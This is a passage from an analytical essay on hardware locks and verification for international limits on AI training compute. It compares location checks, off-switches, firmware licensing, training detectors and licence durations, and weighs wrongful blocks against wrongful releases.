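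*Location checks* show where a chip is, or that it has failed to prove where it is, but leave it running. In the most discussed version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. The holder can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a fast enough reply shows that a chip is near an approved site, and a smuggled chip's reply arrives too late.

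If a chip fails to answer a location check, the silence counts against its holder, as with a dead-man's switch, but the only consequence is a report. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of such checks, the method places a chip within about 50 miles, needs only a software update, and cannot change the chip's performance or disable it. A location check avoids the dilemma because it does not try to physically prevent forbidden use. It is of little use against a state that trains a forbidden model in its own declared data centre, because the chips are where they should be.

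### How close the designs are to use

In April 2026 Ansari used a four-point scale to rate 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or finished systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Ansari rates on-chip metering, the category that includes both the embedded off-switch and flexHEG, as requiring R&D.

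Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work began in January 2027, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then the few companies that now make advanced chips may have more competitors, some of which might sell chips without locks.

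Firmware licensing could come sooner, because much of the hardware already exists. The H100 has counters for operations and for traffic between chips, and designers could add a limit set by the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest route but also the weakest against a hostile holder. Engineers built the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. Firmware licensing might still be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative domestic companies.

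Manufacturers have some experience with slowing the connections between chips. After the American export rules of 2022, Nvidia sold a version of an earlier AI chip in China with a fixed, lower link speed. Restricting which chips may exchange data, rather than how fast, would also require a secure way for chips to identify one another.

Location checks are furthest along. The Action Fund mentions working prototypes on H100 chips, which would meet Ansari's definition of "currently deployable". Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Industry groups had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement does not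 prove that the checks would hold up against a smuggler who tried to defeat them.

The design closest to use cannot stop a training run, and nobody has built the designs that might stop one against a state's will. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch, since treaties most need the least mature mechanisms. Ansari proposes a weaker standard, under which tampering need not be impossible if it leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This standard seems right for verification, but it helps a lock only if inspectors can see the chips often enough and the other states can respond before the forbidden run is finished. Otherwise, inspectors find the evidence after the model already exists, when nobody can undo the wrongful release.

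### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to these proposals is the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling and sets no limits on training. The first version (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required the Department of Commerce to mandate location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. Later drafts gave the department more choice. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, describes a committee version under which on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers might all be acceptable.

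In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill, proposed adding its text to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern, such as one under an American arms embargo. The rules could also require companies to notify the government when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

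The requirements would cover only chips that are meant for data centres and are outside the United States. The Secretary could waive them under certain conditions, including if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. A treaty lock would need a different legal basis, because it would have to cover chips inside the United States as well as those abroad.

The June text gives the government no new power to disable a chip. Nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) This does not forbid the Secretary to require such a mechanism, and the same passage leaves his other enforcement powers alone, so the Action Fund overstates it when it describes it as an explicit ban on kill switches.

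The text also orders later studies of ways to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips, and lets the Secretary require the "enhanced" mechanisms that result from them. A future Secretary might argue that a lock is one of these mechanisms. The argument looks weak, since the whole text is meant to detect diversion, but the wording does not clearly exclude a lock.

The Act was close to becoming law on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put it into the final defence bill, according to Eastland. Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed little, and they expected the text of the defence bill within days. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers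 had circulated revised wording in November, so the clause on kill switches may not survive exactly as it stood in June. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the Act would still check where chips are without controlling what they do.

### Wrongful blocks and wrongful releases in each design

The two errors take a different form in each design, partly because the designs start from different defaults. The table covers the case where an agreement permits some training runs and forbids others.

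| Design | What it permits by default | Wrongful block | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Nothing without a licence | A permitted run stops because a licence is missing or a block fails to accept a valid one | A chip runs without a licence, or the holder uses a valid licence for a forbidden run |
| Firmware licensing | Nothing without a licence | A permitted run stops because a licence is missing or the firmware rejects a valid one | The holder gets past the check, or uses a valid licence for a forbidden run |
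| Programmable guarantees (flexHEG) | Whatever the loaded rules allow | The guarantee processor breaks down, or stops a run that the agreement permits | A forbidden run passes the rules, or the holder defeats the enclosure and keeps the chip working |
| Connection limit | Any job that fits within the group | A permitted run needs more chips than the group contains | The holder combines many groups into one forbidden run |
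| Location check | Everything | None, though a false report may lead officials to penalise an honest owner | Any forbidden run, because the chip keeps working even after a correct report |

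## Telling permitted training from forbidden training

A permissive action link (PAL) checks a code, whatever the weapon will be used for. A lock that enforces a ban on some training must distinguish forbidden runs from permitted ones, which is harder because on each chip both consist of the same multiplications and additions. Condition 2, that the device can mistake one use for the other, is therefore harder to weaken than it was for weapon accidents. Sandia's engineers could choose a unique signal that a fire was unlikely to produce, but nobody designs permitted training to look distinctive, and a state that wants to cheat can imitate it.

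*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring inspectors to approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Officials could exempt activities they considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the 10^24 limit. The paper describes limits on what models can do as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The rules therefore use the number of operations as a proxy for danger, much as a lock on a nuclear weapon uses a code as a proxy for the authority to use it.

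### Counting operations

A chip can count its own operations, but the count does not show whether they train a model or what other chips are contributing. The draft agreement allows *inference* (running a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot's users) with existing models. A good chip of the early 2020s would perform 10^22 operations in nine or ten months of inference. If 100,000 such chips shared a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations, each would perform only 10^21. A per-chip limit low enough to stop that run would therefore also stop permitted inference.

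*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes attaching the computation count to the model instead. Each intermediate result would carry a signed record of the computation that went into it, and the next chip would add its own computation to that record. Anyone checking the finished model could trace the total back to the model's random starting weights.

Some wrongful releases would remain possible. A developer might pass off half-finished work as training data, or train several smaller networks separately and combine them, since a chip has no simple way to detect that a network is part of a larger system. The proposal's designers think that combining or retraining models outside the locked chips would probably help a developer no more than a tenfold increase in computing power would, and they suggest cautious limits on what may leave the locked chips. If the parties allowed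 for a gain of that size by setting the locks at a tenth of the agreed cap, the locks would wrongly block every permitted run between that level and the cap.

### Why a fixed cap drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft agreement uses a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Some inventions bring larger reductions. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction on its own, according to the same research.

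At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after three years produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The lock would still enforce the cap, but the cap would no longer prevent people from training models as capable as those it was meant to block. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. The draft agreement also lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, and that allowance would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. The true rate may be different now, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which many readers will find harder to accept than a limit on chips.

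Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A fixed threshold like this covers more models as training grows, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this one to 10^26. Governments may face pressure to raise a threshold because ordinary models now exceed it, even as better methods give them a reason to lower it.

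A training cap also does not limit capability gained outside training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulation of computing power focused on training because, "for a time", capability came from there. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, which uses no training operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposed agreements, whose strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They conclude that as dangerous training needs less computation, the search for hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A lock on a chip would still work in a hidden data centre, but older chips have no locks.

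### Limiting connected chips

A chip can observe which other chips it exchanges data with, and how fast. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider limits on connection speed especially promising. In their example, a group of 128 chips has a link to the outside that is fast enough for the text users send and receive but too slow for *gradients*. Gradients are the corrections to a model's weights that groups of chips normally exchange throughout a shared training run.

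If a model has 50 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, one full exchange is 100 gigabytes. The draft agreement treats chips as a single cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, the exchange takes 32 seconds, so groups that compute for ten seconds between exchanges spend most of their time waiting.

The developer can avoid most of the waiting by exchanging less often. If each group trains alone for 500 steps of ten seconds before they combine their results, the exchange takes 32 seconds out of about 84 minutes, or less than 1 per cent. The groups' versions of the model diverge while they train alone, which makes the training less effective. How well the limit works now depends on the size of that loss.

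Slow connections between groups of chips would have to waste a very large share of the work to protect a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With no work wasted, 16 H100 chips would need about five years for a run of that size, but 60 groups of 16 would need a month. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 60 groups would cost about $30 million. Even if the slow connections wasted half the work, the run would take only two months. The agreement would forbid this, because it also counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, whatever the speed of their links. But a chip that measures only link speed cannot detect the violation. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to train this way, because a ban would make large sites too conspicuous, and they suggest that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring.

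A connection limit wrongly blocks permitted work that needs many closely linked chips, as a large climate simulation might. Slower links would make distributed training harder, but they would also hamper more of this permitted work, as well as services that send video instead of text.

### Recognising training from its physical traces

A lock could instead try to recognise training while it happens. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that earlier classifiers had identified AI training with about 95 per cent accuracy, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Two studies have since run such tests. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's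 power cables.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | Changes in electric current, ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, at most eight chips together | One Nvidia H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training | 930 ordinary five-second recordings and 680 of disguised training |
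| Task | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% on ordinary recordings |
| Detection of the hardest disguise when it was new to the classifier | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

Training leaves a trace because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Inference needs only a forward pass through the network. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate corrections to the network's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A cheat can spread the energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

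Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training and missed 1.1 per cent of training. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on and, on average, 95 per cent of training under disguises that were new to it. That average falls to 92 per cent if it includes attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. In the hardest case, an attacker who knew the classifier trained only a small add-on to a model and mixed this with a lot of inference. The four methods of disguise Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

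These are good results, but they come from small experiments. A frontier run may use 100,000 chips, and a disguise that works on one will probably work on all, so examining more chips may not help much. The built-in readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips offer little information that an outsider can trust if the owner has modified the chips. The external probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp say it would probably require continuous monitoring on site.

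Errors would also add up over time. Rahman and Tajdari's main results are for half-minute stretches of data. If a lock stopped the chip at every alarm, an error rate of 3.06 per cent would mean about 88 wrongful stops a day on a chip that never trained anything. The lock would therefore have to wait for a pattern of alarms. That would filter out random errors, but not those caused by permitted jobs that consistently resemble training, and such jobs exist. Rahman and Tajdari tested a cruder rule, based only on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, on 286 kinds of non-training work deliberately chosen to be awkward. The rule put 101 of them in the range typical of training.

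Neither study tried to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Both detectors are meant to flag the training of an approved medical model just as they would a forbidden one, and the power draw does not show whether a run is in its first week or its tenth. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* states that "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". The detectors could enforce a ban on all training at a site declared by its owner to be for inference only. At a site where some training is allowed, they can only show that training is happening, which inspectors already know.

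A lock could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes controls that cut a chip's AI performance by up to 80 per cent while slowing most other work much less. This would do less harm than a full stop if the lock acted by mistake. But at a fifth of normal speed, a forbidden training run that would have taken one month would still finish in five.

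### When forbidden runs are rare

If forbidden training is rare, even an accurate detector mostly blocks permitted runs. Suppose developers start 10,000 large training runs a year, 10 of them forbidden, and a detector misclassifies 1 per cent of forbidden runs and 1 per cent of permitted ones. It blocks about 10 forbidden runs (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 100 permitted ones (9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9), so about nine blocks in ten are wrongful. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, which are for an easier task, the detector would block about 10 forbidden runs and about 306 permitted ones. For even half the blocks to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one permitted run in 1,000.

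The detector may still be worth having. It reduces the number of forbidden runs that go ahead from 10 a year to an average of 0.1, but it also causes 100 wrongful blocks a year. That is an improvement if one forbidden run does more than about ten times as much harm as one wrongful block. This is easy to believe if the forbidden model is dangerous and the block lasts a few days, but much less clear if each block ruins months of work.

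A second test would reduce wrongful blocks. If the lock stopped a run only when two independent detectors flagged it, it would wrongly block about one run a year and still catch 9.8 of the 10 forbidden runs. But if a tenth of the detectors' errors had a shared cause, as in the earlier table of combined locks, there would be about 11 wrongful blocks, slightly more than the correct ones. The second test should therefore use different evidence from the first, such as an inspector's visit after an alarm from a power meter.

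Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would choose a more sensitive setting than a cloud company that does not want to flag its customers. When only 10 of 10,000 runs are forbidden, a small change in that setting affects far more permitted runs than forbidden ones.

### Licensing the developer or the run

Licensing seems to avoid the recognition problem, because the chip only has to check a signature, much as a PAL checks a code. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four would have an authority approve training runs in advance and two would license developers or users.

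Someone must still decide which runs deserve a licence, but that decision moves from the chip to the authoriser. This is an improvement because the authoriser can have much more information, enough to distinguish a medical model from a general one. Under the draft agreement, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the operations required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods on an approved list. Officials can also examine copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

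Authorisers can still misjudge danger. An overcautious one will refuse harmless runs, and a careless one will approve a run that produces a dangerous model. The authority would also need about 900 full-time inspectors if there were 10,000 runs a year and two inspectors each spent ten days on every run.

A licence for a named developer requires few decisions, but the developer can use it for any run, including a forbidden one. A licence for a named run is stricter, but somebody has to check that the chips are doing the approved work. The chips could record digital fingerprints of the training data for auditors to compare with the application. Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

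Checking a run against a detailed declaration is easier than recognising forbidden training among everything a chip might do, and is closer to how a strong link compares each signal with a pattern fixed in advance. Licensing by run therefore weakens condition 2 more than the other approaches do. But it strengthens condition 3, because every large permitted run now depends on an authoriser who may be slow, unreachable or unwilling.

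### How much leakage a limit can tolerate

A single unauthorised nuclear detonation is a failure, whereas one unlocked chip can do very little. Even 1,000 chips from the early 2020s would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A designer can therefore accept a higher rate of wrongful release on individual chips to reduce wrongful blocks.

Inspectors can also use "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart describe. A data centre records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million a year, so its owner could leave almost 8 per cent of them unexplained before there was room for such a run. Several sites could pool their unexplained hours, so each would have to stay well below that figure.

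A lower cap on training compute allows fewer unexplained hours. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could leave less than 0.1 per cent of its hours unexplained. Better training methods therefore reduce the margin for error, even if the locks work as well as before, because they make a lower cap necessary.

The tolerance does not extend to completed forbidden runs either. The detector in the base-rate example misses one such run every ten years on average. Even one may be too many, because the developer can copy the finished model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

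## Keeping permitted training running

A lock that classifies training runs correctly can still stop a permitted one if a circuit breaks or a licence does not arrive. This risk exists because permitted work has to pass through the lock (condition 1). The harm depends on whether anyone can repair the error in time (condition 4).

### Ten thousand blocks that must all work

In Petrie's embedded off-switch, a chip with 10,000 security blocks gives correct results only if every block works. If each block independently has a probability q of failing during the chip's life, the chance that at least one fails and disables the chip is 1 − (1 − q)^10,000.

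| Failure rate per block (q) | Share of chips disabled | Out of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1% | 100 |

A lock made of 10,000 parts would disable most chips even if each part failed only once in 10,000 cases. To lose fewer than one chip in 1,000, the manufacturer would need parts that fail only about once in ten million cases.

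Chips also fail for other reasons. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering from failures during AI training, puts the average time between failures at 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most graphics processors (GPUs), the usual type of AI chip. That is about one failure a year for every ten chips, so owners would hardly notice a lock that disabled another 1 per cent of their chips over five years.

Such low failure rates also look achievable. The blocks would contain about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. If one chip in ten fails each year, and the blocks cause failures in proportion to their share of the transistors, block failures would disable about 0.05 per cent of chips a year. Over five years, that would be 0.25 per cent of chips, or one block failing in every four million.

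This estimate covers only random faults, whereas a design flaw in a block would appear in every copy on every chip. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods that chip designers already use for other ready-made circuits to keep the risk down.

Factory testing would catch blocks that never worked, but not every weakness that heavy use brings out later. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of chip faults in AI training, notes that training pushes hardware to its limits and can activate hidden defects that would probably pass factory stress tests.

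Spare circuits would help with later faults, but they would also help an attacker. Suppose a chip could route around any five failed blocks. If one block in 10,000 failed, about 0.06 per cent of chips would have too many failures to work, instead of 63 per cent. But in the earlier example, an attacker who ruined one block in 1,000 while disabling the lock got only one working chip out of 22,000. With five spares, the attacker would get one out of 15. A manufacturer could instead bypass the few blocks that fail its tests before it sells the chip. Each chip would lose about one block at most, but every block would need a bypass, and attackers would look for a way to trigger those bypasses.

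### How long a licence should last

Petrie would make licences last for days, so there is time to restore a broken connection or send new licences another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre.

But a dead-man's switch responds the same way to an outage as to a withdrawal of permission. Each extra day that a chip can keep running during an outage is therefore also an extra day that it can keep training after the authoriser withdraws permission.

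A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieving 40 per cent of that in practice, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400). If permission is withdrawn, a developer with a seven-day licence can still perform up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the licence expires. That is close to what Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. With a thirty-day licence, the maximum is about 10^26 FLOP.

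A seven-day licence may cover much less than seven days of an outage. If the owner renews it only when the old one runs out, an outage may begin when only an hour is left. Topping it up to seven days every morning ensures that at least six days remain when an outage begins.

Whether a week's computation is too much depends on the limit. The cluster would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so any licence long enough to cover a one-day outage would also allow a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, which the cluster would reach in just under three days. It would take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

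*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by engineers at Meta, reports that developers have trained recent models on 100,000 to 200,000 chips. Eight weeks on 100,000 chips comes to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. One more week would not be enough to train such a model from scratch, but it could finish one already in its last week, so an authoriser who discovered a forbidden run that late could no longer stop it.

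Giving larger clusters shorter licences would ease the problem. A site with 1,000 chips could have thirty days left on its licence when permission was withdrawn and still perform only about 10^24 FLOP before the licence expired. A large data centre can afford several independent connections, so it could manage with licences that last a day or two. The authoriser would have to count all of an owner's sites together, since an owner could cheat by spreading one training run over many small sites.

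### Operations, days and slow running

The embedded off-switch counts operations. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which sets out the firmware design, proposes counting clock cycles instead, because they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Whether an allowance is counted in operations or in days matters most in an outage. With an allowance in operations, the owner can make it last by running only urgent work, so seven days' worth lasts seventy days at a tenth of the normal load. Stretching it this way doesn't change the total computation possible after a withdrawal. An allowance in days runs out on schedule however little the chip does, and it permits more training if the developer learns to use the chips more efficiently. Counting operations therefore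 suits a limit on training better, because the limit is itself a number of operations.

In the embedded design, each block counts only the operation it controls, but different jobs use different parts of a chip at different rates. If a job used one block twice as often as the authoriser had assumed, that block would use up its allowance in half the expected time and stop the job.

The firmware design lets an owner store several licences on the chip, so the chip can start the next one without a pause. But the owner can also hoard licences in case the authoriser stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that the chip has used its old licences before they issue more. This would limit both the hoard and how long an honest owner can keep training during a licensing outage.

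A *grace mode* would make the end of a licence less abrupt. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. At that speed, the cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about eight years to perform 10^26. Two days at full speed followed by thirty at 1 per cent would allow about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a third of what a seven-day licence allows. The owner would have a month to fix the connection.

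Slow running is enough to save unfinished work and keep small jobs going. It wouldn't help much with urgent work, because a reply that normally takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes. For a cap of 10^24, the grace mode would also have to end after a few weeks, or the developer could use it to reach the cap.

Nvidia already uses something similar to make customers pay for software. According to *Licensing*, a page of Nvidia's product documentation, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can share a chip with others) that starts without a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes. Its computing performance then drops to an idle level, and recovers immediately when it gets a valid licence. This shows that a gradual penalty is practical, but it is little evidence of how well one would resist a hostile state, because this software lock is meant for paying customers.

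### Power cuts, overloaded servers and lost keys

In the embedded design, a power cut resets the blocks' allowances to zero, so a chip with six days of allowance left needs new licences after a ten-second cut. The reset stops the owner from saving a copy of a full allowance and restoring it after using it up. To keep the allowance safely while the power is off, the chip would need memory that nobody outside it can rewrite. In the firmware design, the chip also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, but it can restart on a stored licence without contacting anybody.

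The embedded design therefore works badly in a storm that cuts both power and communications. A courier could still carry the chips' random numbers out and bring the signed licences back. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the random numbers would take up about 16 gigabytes and the signatures about 64, so both would fit on one memory stick. The chips would have to stay switched on until the courier returned, because a restart would presumably generate new random numbers and make the licences useless.

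Restarts are an even bigger problem for a variant that uses no cryptography. In this variant, each block shares a stock of secret bits with the authoriser, and every licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years. A chip that restarted every day would use up those licences in just over three months. Each further licence would then make it easier for an attacker to guess a valid one.

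Restarting many chips at once would also strain the authoriser's servers. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all renewing twice a day, which requires two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be ten times as many. The strain would be greatest after a failure that outlasted the chips' reserves, because all the blocks would need a licence at the same time. Servers built only for the average load would take 12 hours to issue one to every block, while servers with ten times that capacity would need a little over an hour.

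Losing every copy of the secret key would be far worse, because nobody could replace the matching public key wired into each block. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could repair the loss by replacing the public key with a firmware update, but a thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also use an update to install his own key.

An authoriser could also split the secret key into three parts, any two of which are enough to sign. As with the three locks, any two of which must open, this would make the whole key much less likely to be lost or stolen, provided that the parts are not lost or stolen together.

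### The expired certificate of December 2018

The British mobile operator O2 lost its data services at 4:30 am on 6 December 2018. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers. At times people could not make calls or receive messages.

Software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson failed because a security certificate in it had expired. (A certificate is a signed digital statement used to verify a system, usually valid until a fixed date.) Nobody had attacked the network or withheld anything from it. Ericsson reported in its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published the same day, that the fault had disrupted networks running either of two versions of the software in several countries.

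One of them was in Japan. SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* records an outage from 1:39 p.m. to 6:04 p.m., starting nine minutes after O2's. The two companies ran separate networks on different continents, so their failures would normally have been independent. They failed together because both relied on the same supplier's certificate. Chips that rely on one authoriser would have the same weakness, and building a second data centre would not protect their owners.

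O2 had tested the software before accepting it, and Ofcom judged its testing robust. But the tests were not designed to find this kind of error, and Ericsson had not told O2 that the certificate was built into the software. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, partly because the cause was unusual. They then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network as customers reconnected. The operator of a licensing service might have to do the same.

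A locked chip with two days of allowance left could have kept running through an outage as long as O2's, provided the failure was in the authoriser's servers. The allowance would not help if something on the chip itself had expired, because the licence check would still fail. Petrie's embedded design avoids this fault because its wired-in public key has no expiry date. However, nobody can rewrite a circuit that contains a comparable mistake, whereas Ericsson could replace its faulty software within a day.

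### How often training stops anyway

Large training runs already stop often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 H100 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions over a 54-day period, or about one every three hours. Meta still used more than 90 per cent of the time for effective training because its systems restarted the run automatically.

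They could do this because of *checkpoints*, saved copies of the partly trained model. After a failure, the chips load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. More recent runs have had higher effective training time. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 per cent for a job on about 32,000 chips, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 per cent for a three-month job on 9,600.

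Larger clusters are harder to keep running, because in the usual arrangement one failed chip stops all the others. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. Their method divides the chips into groups and restarts only the group with the failure while the rest keep training, which raises the figure to 80 per cent.

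Lock faults would add few interruptions. If they disabled 1 per cent of 100,000 chips over five years, they would cause about one more interruption every two days, compared with the 80 a day that Meta's engineers already expect. Failed renewals could cause more. With daily licences, the cluster would need a billion renewals a day, so even one failure in a billion would mean one interruption a day. But an owner who renews well before the allowance runs out can try again if a renewal fails.

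An outage that stopped the whole cluster for a day would extend an eight-week run by less than 2 per cent, which is below the 3 to 5 per cent that the 32,000-chip job lost to ordinary failures. It would still be expensive. At the draft agreement's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 chips cost roughly $3.1 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $1.7 million wasted per idle day, not counting staff, buildings and lost business. But the company would still have its model, and it can calculate this loss and insure against it.

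### Daily use and a single emergency

A chip lock would be in use every day, so many of its faults would show while there was time to fix them. If 100,000 chips each renewed once a day for a year without a failure, that would be 36.5 million successful trials. If the trials were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that renewals fail less than once in 12 million attempts.

A stored nuclear weapon provides no such record. Crews can test codes and engineers can test parts, but in peacetime nobody takes a stockpiled weapon through the whole sequence from a president's order to a detonation. That is why the corroded W47 warheads could look sound even though many would have been duds. If a weapon fails in a war, the crew has no checkpoint to go back to and probably no time to repair it.

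Daily use is a limited test, though. The Ericsson certificate worked every day until it expired, then failed for many customers at once. A year of successful renewals is weak evidence that the system will work on a future date, or that it would cope if every chip restarted together. Engineers could test for both by setting the clocks forward on a test system and occasionally cutting off a few data centres on purpose. A licensing authority can run such drills because they cause only some delay, whereas no government can rehearse the full use of its arsenal.

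Some faults may also stay hidden in everyday use. If one block runs out of allowance before its neighbours, the chip might produce wrong results for a while instead of stopping. Developers already have trouble with chips that make errors without reporting them. *LLM-PRISM* cites a Google estimate that such an error occurred every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors of this general kind to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days.

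A lock that fails this way could do more damage to a permitted run than an outage would, since the developer might not know which checkpoints were still good. The firmware design handles this better because a chip without a valid licence blocks all computation and sends an error message, so the owner knows at once what is wrong. An embedded lock could be built to do the same as soon as any block's allowance ran low.

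Condition 4 therefore applies much less strongly to wrongly blocked training than to wrongly blocked nuclear weapons. Most faults and outages delay training by days and cost money, but the developer can resume. The main exception is the loss of a hardwired key, which no later repair could undo.

### Work that cannot wait

The same chips also run finished models, and some of that work cannot resume where it left off. If a hospital used a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, patients could die within minutes of the chips stopping. The same might be true of a model that helped to control a power grid or guide air traffic. O2's network recovered completely, but its customers could not get back the calls they had missed.

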